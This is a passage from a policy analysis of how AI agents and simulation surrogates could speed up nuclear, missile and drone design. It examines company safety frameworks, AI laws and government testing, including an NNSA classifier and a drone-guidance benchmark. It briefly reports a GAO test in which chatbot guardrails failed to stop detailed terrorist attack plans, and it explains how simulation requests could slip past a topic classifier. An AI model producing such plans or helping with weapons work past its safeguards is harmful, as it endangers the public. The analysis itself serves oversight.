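| State without the material | Producing it without being stopped | Little or none |
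| Non-state group seeking a nuclear weapon | Material, facilities and staff | Very little |
| Maker of missiles or drones | Parts, production and flight tests | Varies widely by weapon |

Established nuclear powers would gain first, because they already have the simulations, test data and specialists, but design time is probably not their main constraint. A modest upgrade leaves most of the warhead unchanged, so design calculations may take only a small share of the decade that Generous and colleagues mention. If that share is 10%, a hundredfold speed-up would save about one year.

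Bajema and Zarka write that states with strong technical expertise have the most to gain, but their appendix suggests that AI may matter more to new nuclear states than to established ones, which have already optimised their designs. Both can be true. An established power gains little from using AI to redesign a weapon that works, but more from using it to design a new type, as the NNSA now wants to do. A newcomer has more to learn but lacks the data needed to make a surrogate trustworthy.

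The effect of faster design on a newcomer also depends on whether it already has the fissile material. A state that is still producing material can work on the design while it does so, and faster design would not bring its first weapon sooner. Once a state has the material, the date depends on the remaining engineering, and saving even a few months would leave other governments less time to respond. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know the whole process for producing nuclear fuel but have not built weapons. However, if personal computers were adequate for simple weapons in 1998, calculation is unlikely to take up much of the remaining engineering time.

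A non-state group would face all these obstacles with fewer resources. Bajema and Zarka point out that such groups also compare weapons of mass destruction with conventional ones, which are usually much easier to acquire and control. Many of these groups could buy a drone more easily than design one.

Design may take a larger share of the time for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones, because their makers need no nuclear material and can test complete weapons freely. Established arms companies would benefit first, for the same reasons as established nuclear powers. There are no public figures for how long each stage takes, so outsiders cannot tell whether design's share is closer to 30% or 80%.

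### The fear that science will outrun defence planning

Generous and colleagues are worried partly because warhead work is slow. Armed forces choose major weapons decades ahead, based on what they expect rivals' scientists to achieve. The US Navy formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to keep the class in service until late this century. If AI brings discoveries much sooner than planners expected, a rival could find a way to defeat such a system before the Navy can change it.

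Part of their evidence is the 45,000-fold speed-up reported for the weather model FourCastNet. They calculate that, with computing speed doubling every 18 months, faster hardware alone would not have delivered that gain until 2045. The arithmetic is right, since 45,000 is about 15.5 doublings, which would take about 23 years. But the 45,000-fold figure does not come from a like-for-like comparison.

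The AI weather forecasts now in daily use have brought smaller gains. By the same method, the speed-up from ECMWF's AI ensemble equals about five years of hardware progress, and NOAA's reduction in computing equals about 13. These gains are still large, but faster calculation shortens a weapons programme only to the extent that calculation was delaying it.

Their argument about mass search is stronger. They estimate that, for a problem such as codebreaking, a team of experts might spend a million dollars on one promising idea, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents an idea, the agents are worth using even if each of their ideas is three million times less likely to succeed.

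This works only when checking an answer is cheap, as Generous and colleagues make clear. If every idea needed a $100,000 physical test, an expert's attempt would cost $1.1 million and an agent's about $100,000. Agents would then be worth using only if each attempt was at least an eleventh as likely to succeed as an expert's. A simulation can screen out many bad ideas before physical testing, but a large search also tends to pick designs that the simulation or surrogate overrates. Mass search therefore threatens codes much more than it speeds up the development of warheads, which states can't fully test under the moratorium. Small drones fall in between because their makers can test them cheaply in flight.

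Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority, though they rightly add that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret. They also think it a reasonable guess that adversaries are using, or soon will use, AI agents to produce and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week. They give no evidence for that number, and it supports their case for a large new AI facility at laboratories like their own.

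Pruet later wrote a more cautious paper with researchers at OpenAI. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science and no sound way to project the effect. They imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, so that a century of military science happens every decade. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold overall gain would require about 91% of the work to become 100 times faster. Building the sensors and testing them at sea would have to account for no more than the remaining 9%.

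They also leave open who would benefit. If useful AI needs far more computing than anyone has yet invested in, only the United States and perhaps China could afford it. If it needs very little computing, small groups might develop dangerous capabilities too. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well militaries absorb it.

### Whether covert programmes would stay detectable

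Allison and Herzog take up a different danger, that a state might build nuclear weapons without anyone noticing. Their model gives would-be nuclear states a score for their ability to avoid detection, starting at 20, and gives monitors a score for their ability to detect, starting at 50. Technology raises both scores, and the gap between them determines q, the chance that monitors catch a covert attempt. If states make λ attempts a year, the expected number that go undetected in T years is

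R(T) = ∫ λ(t)·(1 − q(t)) dt, from 0 to T

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R). The model begins with λ = 0.05, or one attempt every 20 years. Allison and Herzog then vary how fast AI and other technologies help states hide, how much governments invest in detection, and whether more states try once hiding becomes easy.

| Initial doubling time of the ability to hide | Ordinary detection | Major investment in detection | Ordinary detection, more states tempted | Major investment, more states tempted |
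|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The percentages are the chances of at least one undetected attempt in ten years. The 76% figure depends heavily on the assumption that temptation can multiply the number of attempts by up to four. Without that assumption, the chance could never exceed 36%, however good AI became, because the model includes so few attempts and the chance of detection never falls below 10%. Allison and Herzog say they chose plausible figures for temptation without a historical precedent to base them on.

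They also accept that material and production capacity would constrain even a state with superintelligent design tools, so they cap its score at 120. Ordinary detection reaches only 59 and the major investment only 82, so the cap slows the hiding state but does not keep it behind the monitors permanently. Even in the most reassuring case, the equations put it ahead about four months after the ten-year period ends.

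A bigger problem for judging surrogates is that one score covers everything from weapon design to hiding a factory. Allison and Herzog explain that monitors concentrate on the production of nuclear material because the later work can take place in small laboratories. Faster design would shorten this later stage, which monitors already find hard to see, but would not hide the production of material. AI and 3D printing would hinder detection more if they made production plants smaller or easier to conceal, which Allison and Herzog consider possible but do not measure.

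Allison and Herzog also answer a more optimistic argument from Montgomery, a scholar who expects states to struggle to build new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they did with complicated hardware in the past. They reply that commercial AI is so widespread that states probably already have people who can use it, much as Ukraine's drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. This is convincing for software but not for handling nuclear material, because no hobby gives people comparable practice.

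Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organise the problem and say it is not a forecast. Used that way, it provides a reasonable argument for improving detection early.

### Proliferation and arms racing

The limits on material, data and staff are strong reasons to doubt that surrogates will cause much nuclear proliferation, which is the acquisition of nuclear weapons by new states or groups. They are weaker reasons to doubt that surrogates will contribute to arms racing, in which states that already have a type of weapon compete to build more or better ones.

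On proliferation, Williams argues that nobody can simply tell AI to design a nuclear weapon and get anything useful. That is probably true of a novice, who could neither build the design nor tell whether it would work. But the argument is weak where it relies on the two huge computers behind Aires Tide, given the Energy Department's conclusion about personal computers and simple weapons. The argument also doesn't cover a state that has its own specialists and simulation programs and could run a downloadable AI model on isolated computers.

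Such states are the ones that could race to develop weapons. Williams, who expects that developing new weapons quickly would discourage rivals, says the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, not an arms race. Generous and colleagues also want a wide range of alternative weapons ready, but acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race.

Faster design would increase the variety of weapons more than their number, since production limits how many warheads a state can build. New types could still be destabilising. A warhead unlike any a state has tested would be harder to validate by simulation, which could add to the pressure to resume explosive tests.

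Rivals would also have to guess how much faster the work had become. Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders could observe almost nothing. If the true speedup is 1.4 times but a rival believes it is nearly five times, the rival may build weapons to match the larger figure.

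## Which weapons company safety frameworks and AI laws cover

AI companies write their own safety rules, called frontier safety frameworks. A framework typically lists the dangers the company will test for, sets capability thresholds, and commits the company to extra protection once a model crosses one. These frameworks mostly address people with modest training who want a biological or chemical weapon, but states with working weapons programmes would probably be the first to gain from faster weapons design.

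OpenAI and Anthropic have both dropped the safety framework thresholds that included nuclear weapons. The main AI laws name nuclear and radiological weapons but let each company decide what to test. Neither the frameworks nor the laws set a threshold for missiles, drones or bombs, and they cover almost no surrogates.

### OpenAI's decision of April 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a single category for all CBRN weapons. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept biological and chemical weapons as a "tracked" category, alongside cyberattack and AI self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research). It made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research" category.

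For a tracked category, OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, and tests any model that might reach either before releasing it. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. For a research category, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm might happen, develop ways to measure it, and share summaries where it can. It may strengthen safeguards on nuclear matters in consultation with the US government, but the framework doesn't require it to do so in response to any test result.

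OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it drew partly from Meta's framework:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
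- Net new: nobody could do the same thing at that scale, at that cost or with those people using the tools of, say, 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI gives two reasons for the move rather than going through the five criteria for nuclear weapons one by one. The first seems to be about measurability. Basic facts about weapon design are public, but the extensive expertise needed for a working weapon is classified, so a company can't fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The second seems to be about plausibility, since there are physical barriers such as getting fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI prioritises nuclear research over radiological research because the harm could be so much greater, so severity is clearly not the obstacle.

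The physical argument is the better one. It matches what Bajema and Zarka's experts said about nuclear material, but it is much weaker for a state that already has the material.

The measurement argument concerns what a company can test, not how dangerous a model is, and it is somewhat circular. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, OpenAI describes tracked categories as established areas with mature evaluations. A risk can therefore go untracked because nobody has built good tests for it, and a company that doesn't track a risk has less reason to build those tests.

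The nuclear category covers a model's ability to "significantly accelerate the development of" a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". Faster design using surrogates could count as acceleration, but the requirement to remain undetected fits a covert programme, not an established nuclear power that designs warheads openly.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi complained that the new version downgraded and excluded key risk areas, but the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more favourable to the research categories. OpenAI demoted nuclear weapons in the new version, a milder change than its complete removal of persuasion from the framework.

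OpenAI still builds its models to refuse high-risk weapons requests and tests whether they do. These tests reveal little about specially configured versions like the one behind Aires Tide.

Neither set of categories includes conventional weapons. OpenAI instead covers them in its usage policy, which bans weapons development. The company can enforce that ban by blocking answers and closing accounts, without ever testing how well the model can do the banned task.

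### The governance document of May 2026, and what followed

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document brings back CBRN as a single heading, and its definition includes help with designing and developing weapons. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident.

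The tiers underneath that heading are narrower than the heading:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Adds little to public sources, or gives experts minor help |
| 2 | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat |
| 3 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological one without human intervention |

The only example of a new threat in Tier 3 is a biological agent. OpenAI repeats its 2025 reasoning on nuclear weapons almost word for word and promises more research. A model that saved warhead designers a great deal of time would therefore have no obvious place above Tier 1 unless it was also good at biology or chemistry. The scale seems to have been designed mainly around novices, then biologists, and it includes little about experts in other fields.

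OpenAI's framework has since come under strain for a different reason, the hacking ability of a new model. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model in development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, mainly to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and still applied the April 2025 framework.

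Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety arguments before any large training run could continue, and said a framework for them was coming. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, is organised by stage, from research to internal use to public release. OpenAI does not seem to have moved nuclear weapons back to the tracked list in any of these documents.

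There is also some doubt about who would do the promised research. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), but OpenAI says the team remains. A research category depends much more on whether somebody is working on it than a tracked category does, because a tracked category comes with tests that outsiders can ask about after each release.

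### Anthropic's threshold for state programmes

Anthropic once had the threshold that came closest to covering a state's use of AI to develop weapons faster. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), a March 2025 update added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". Version 2.2, issued that May, still had thresholds for all four kinds of CBRN weapon.

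Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) covers neither state weapons programmes nor nuclear and radiological weapons. The company rewrote the whole policy in February, and it now has two weapons thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons. The first applies to a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training make a known kind of weapon. The second applies to a model that can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new one. "Well-resourced" means something like having millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes, which is far less than a national weapons laboratory has.

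Another threshold in the policy concerns AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic lists "weapons development" as one of four examples. The protections it recommends to the industry at this level are meant to hold even against users backed by leading states. As written, this is very nearly the right threshold for surrogates and the agents that use them.

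In practice, Anthropic evaluates only one of the four fields, AI research itself. It argues that this field suits current models, is easier to assess, and could quickly lead to all the other dangers. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed when models could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. Neither condition requires measuring anything about weapons.

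One defence of this is that AI research ability may serve as an early warning, as Anthropic suggested in 2024 when it first added an AI research threshold. A model that can replace AI researchers can probably do a lot of other engineering too. The warning would come in time if models could replace AI researchers before they could do that other engineering.

Setting up and running simulations seems easier to automate than AI research, so a weapons team could get much of the benefit of AI simulation agents well before a model reaches the AI research threshold. Neelan and Seshaditya's airflow agent ran on a 14-billion-parameter model, and the fusion agents at Livermore ran on commercial models that nobody has described as able to replace an AI company's research staff. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

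### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a Chinese laboratory

Google DeepMind is the exception among the largest developers. Its Frontier Safety Framework has a CBRN domain with a "critical capability level" that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. In September 2025, the company narrowed its definitions to the most serious threats (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. The CBRN level concerns extra help towards mass harm for actors with low or medium resources, so it would still fit poorly with a weapons state that has its own laboratories.

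Meta's February 2025 framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear weapons. Its licence terms for the Llama models ban military and nuclear uses, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. A company can waive its usage policy for a customer it approves, and in this field that customer may well be a weapons programme.

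xAI, which makes the Grok models, names all four kinds of CBRN weapon in its risk management framework of August 2025. The public benchmarks it relies on there measure knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. Both this text and Meta's predate California's law, which requires large developers to explain how they handle nuclear risk as well, so they are best treated as a minimum.

In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed developer, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The laboratory then assessed models in seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, cyberattack and self-replication, but not nuclear weapons. DeepSeek and Alibaba do not seem to have published frameworks with thresholds of this kind.

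| Developer | Version | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025, with a governance document of May 2026 | Subject of research, no threshold | Usage policy only |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | No threshold, usage policy only | "Weapons development" named, but not evaluated |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025, amended April 2026 | Tracked, under a shared CBRN threshold | Absent |
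| Meta | February 2025 | Usage policy only | Usage policy only |
| xAI | August 2025 | Named, but without a benchmark | Absent |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025 | Absent | Absent |

### What the laws name

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate others. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's definition of CBRN risk in the governance document closely follows the Code's. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a company could add missiles or drones to its own list,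 but the Code doesn't mention them.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

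That definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include the NNSA's own use of a licensed model. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. If an agent sets up a simulation and a separate simulator does the physics, lawyers could dispute whether the agent's model materially contributed. The EU's Act has a similar gap for states, because it doesn't apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

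New York's RAISE Act is now close to California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also named CBRN weapons and set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but added a condition that the training compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, on the understanding that amendments would align its definitions with California's. It is due to apply from January 2027.

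| Instrument | Weapons named | Models reached | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN | General-purpose, normally above 10²⁵ operations | Voluntary route to complying with the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | CBRN | General-purpose, above 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | CBRN | Much as in California, once amended | Due to apply from January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | CBRN | Above 10²⁶, or above 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |

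The laws cover nuclear weapons more broadly than most of the frameworks do, at least in what they name, but they don't specify what a company has to measure. OpenAI's document for both jurisdictions has one paragraph on nuclear risk, in which the company explains why the subject is hard to study and promises to keep studying it. That may well be enough to comply with the laws.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge of missiles as well as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is guidance, not law, and it sets no capability thresholds. It addresses the risk that extremists could learn about these weapons from a chatbot, but not the use of surrogates by engineers.

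### Why a surrogate falls outside

California's law applies only to models that developers train on broad data, design for general output and can adapt to a wide range of distinct tasks. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on airliner wings meet none of these conditions. A physics foundation model such as Walrus is harder to classify because it learns many kinds of flow, but its range of tasks is still small compared with a language model's. The European Commission's guidelines generally define a general-purpose model as one that can generate language, images or video. A network that outputs pressures would not qualify, however much computing went into it.

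The compute thresholds would exclude nearly all surrogates anyway. The slowest of the *SuperWing* networks trained for 38 hours on one graphics card. If the card managed a quadrillion operations a second the whole time, which is generous, the total is

38 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰

California's threshold is about 730,000 times higher and the EU's about 73,000 times higher. Ashton and colleagues' much broader airflow model cost $0.4 million to train. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour and the same chip speed, that buys about 7 × 10²³ operations, still 14 times below the EU's threshold and 140 times below California's.

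Counting the simulations a surrogate learns from, as well as its training, would make little difference to most civilian surrogates, even if the simulations use most of the computing. At Ashton and colleagues' 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations for a detailed car simulation, a developer would need about 36 million runs to reach 10²⁵ operations. The weapons laboratories may do far more simulation than a car maker, but these laws are not aimed at them.

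Company frameworks miss surrogates for a simpler reason: each company writes rules for its own models, and other organisations build most surrogates.

An agent that calls a surrogate is partly covered, because the general-purpose model that runs it may be a frontier model. OpenAI's framework covers agents, including some that the company uses only internally, and OpenAI aims to test models with the best tools and supporting software available. But the framework has no nuclear or conventional weapons category to apply this testing to.

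Smaller agents also fall below the compute thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A 14-billion-parameter model like the one *AutoFOAM* uses would therefore need about 120 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens.

### The lower threshold for biology

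Regulators have tried a different approach to specialised models once, in biology. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the models' safety test results. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. At least one model, the protein model ESM3, passed the lower threshold. Its developers reported in 2024 that its training took just over 10²⁴ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

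The order's lower number implied that a narrow model can be dangerous with far less computing than a chatbot needs. The order had no equivalent for physics models. There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently. Public databases hold enormous numbers of biological sequences, so almost any well-funded group could train a protein model. The data for a warhead surrogate is classified and comes from simulation programs that very few organisations have. The case is weaker for aircraft and missiles, because there are public airflow datasets, some of them large.

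Copying the 10²³ threshold across would not have helped much. By the estimates above, it would cover Ashton and colleagues' broad airflow model, whose users would mostly be civilian, and miss the narrower *SuperWing* networks by a factor of about 700. A surrogate for one family of weapons would probably be narrow too. The amount of computing is also a poor guide to what a surrogate is for, since two networks of the same size, trained with the same amount of computing, could simulate an airliner wing and a missile.

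## What has been tested, and what misuse has been found

A few companies and governments have tested for dangers that no framework or law requires them to consider. In September 2026 Anthropic published a test in which AI models wrote flight software for a simulated drone, and described six cases of people using its Claude models for conventional weapons work. The US government lists nuclear and conventional weapons as subjects for testing but has published almost nothing about either. No public safety test seems to measure whether a model can build or use a surrogate for weapons design.

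### What the US government said it would test

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was then the government's main office for testing commercial AI models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists radiological and nuclear security and "conventional military capabilities" among the subjects the taskforce would cover. Neither the company frameworks nor the main AI laws set a threshold for conventional weapons, so the taskforce's stated scope was broader than both.

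The taskforce also included the laboratories best placed to find out whether a commercial model is good at weapons simulation. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names ten national laboratories that joined at the start, including Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, which have the warhead simulation programs and the people who build surrogates for related problems. Another member, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, described its part in an article that gave no results and mentioned only evaluating models before release to see whether they could help with harmful activities (PNNL, 2024).

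Later statements of priorities were narrower. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) told it to lead unclassified evaluations and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The phrase "such as" means the list may not be complete. Nuclear weapons may also be missing because unclassified tests can't cover them in much depth and the NNSA already leads that work. This explanation is less convincing for conventional weapons, since much of the relevant engineering is not secret.

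In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement does not name any type of weapon. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the priorities as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, the same three in the 2025 statement.

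Two terms of the agreements would help test simulation skill. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model can do and not just what it refuses to do. Such a version is probably also closer to the specially configured model that the weapons laboratories used for Aires Tide. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where a laboratory could use realistic problems.

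TRAINS still exists, with more than ten agencies taking part as of May 2026. It may well have tested models on weapons simulation, but outsiders can't tell, because the public record lists 40 evaluations without giving their subjects or results.

### What the American and British institutes have published

CAISI's best-known reports compare Chinese models with American ones. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro used nine public benchmarks in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, plus an internal test of porting software tools between programming languages. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) praises CAISI's published research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. A model that does well at coding and science will probably be better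 than average at running simulations, but these scores don't show how much better, or whether it can tell a good simulation from a bad one.

The reports stopped in the summer. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not mention nuclear or conventional weapons. Developers whose models pass a threshold can choose to give the government access to them for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

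*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, found that the centre had still not resumed publishing and had no permanent head. It had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That is probably too little to test every subject on the 2024 list in depth, though the weapons laboratories have much larger budgets.

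Even some rules for the new cyber tests are not public. The order's threshold for which models it covers is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The voluntary framework for developers is unclassified, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the department had already taken down its web page about the May agreements without explaining why.

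The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the head of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances act as independent assessors. The objection would apply at least as strongly to tests of weapons simulation, because even fewer outsiders could check the work.

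Secrecy about testing began before June, however. NIST's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in 2024, did not provide for public transparency about tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The lack of public results on nuclear and conventional weapons is therefore weak evidence that nobody ran the tests, and better evidence that the public should not expect to see the results.

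Britain has given its AI Security Institute a bigger role. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* contrasts it with CAISI, whose tests have little influence over what happens to a model. The British government gave the institute its present name in February 2025 and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns. The institute has published a lot on several of these, and on AI systems that escape human control, but it does not seem to have published a test of weapons simulation either.

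The GAO, Congress's audit office, also published a test in November 2026. Its investigators got detailed plans for terrorist attacks out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). It is worrying that the guardrails failed on all four, but the result has little bearing on surrogates, because planning an attack takes quite different skills from simulating a weapon.

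### A classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons

Anthropic has given the most detailed public account of testing AI models for nuclear risks. It began working with the NNSA in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it. Neither organization seems to have published the results. In August 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that the two had built after the red-teaming to separate concerning conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones.

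The NNSA could not hand over classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. They got round this in four steps:

- The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it.
- Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
- Anthropic generated artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
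- The NNSA checked whether the results matched the right labels, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the classifier.

There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Those three figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of concerning prompts that it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them, so the perfect score on harmless prompts is encouraging but doesn't establish that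 false alarms are rare.

This matters because far fewer than 73% of real conversations are concerning. Suppose that ten in every million are, and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would then catch nine or ten real cases per million and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Both rates are invented, since Anthropic has published neither. When the company ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, some false alarms came from users who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

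The classifier seems to work fairly well for detecting when people ask Claude about nuclear weapons. But the 94.8% measures how well it classifies conversations by topic, not how well Claude can run simulations. The score might be the same whether a model could run a weapons simulation perfectly or not at all.

It could also miss simulation work that has a nuclear purpose. An engineer can ask for help speeding up a program, fitting a neural network to a table of numbers or finding out why a run crashed without mentioning what the numbers describe, so the request looks the same whether it comes from a car maker or a weapons programme. Once somebody has trained a surrogate and runs it on their own computer, there is no conversation to screen.

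It is unclear whether the partnership has lasted. In late February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute with the company over military use of Claude. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts and uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic can presumably keep running the classifier alone, but it would find it hard to update the list of warning signs without people who have access to classified information.

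### Anthropic's test of conventional weapons skill

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, published on 10 September 2026, describes tests in which AI models act as weapons engineers. No other developer seems to have gone this far in public. Each model gets a written brief and a simulated small drone. It writes software to fly the drone, launches it, receives the kind of data a human engineer would get from a test flight, revises the software and launches again. The main test, which measures guidance to a target, allows 12 launches per trial.

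Anthropic tested four of its own models and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Each model made 540 launches in total, across five trials at each of nine difficulty levels.

| Model | Hits at the easiest level | Hits over all 540 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 10% |
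| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0.7% |

Opus 5 was also the only model to write its own simple physics simulation of the drone and test its software there before using up a launch.

The overall percentages depend heavily on which levels Anthropic chose to include. The easiest level accounted for 48 of Opus 5's roughly 108 hits and nearly all of Kimi K3's, while every model failed the hardest levels. With more easy levels, all the scores would have been higher. The 20% is therefore useful for comparing models, but it does not estimate how often a real drone would hit anything.

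The percentages also include every launch in a trial, even the early ones when a model is still finding its mistakes. A model that missed eight times and then hit four times in a row would score 33%, although its final software might be quite reliable. Launches within a trial also share much of the same software, so 540 launches provide less information than 540 independent launches would. Luck could easily explain the gap between the two Mythos models, but the gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is far too large for that.

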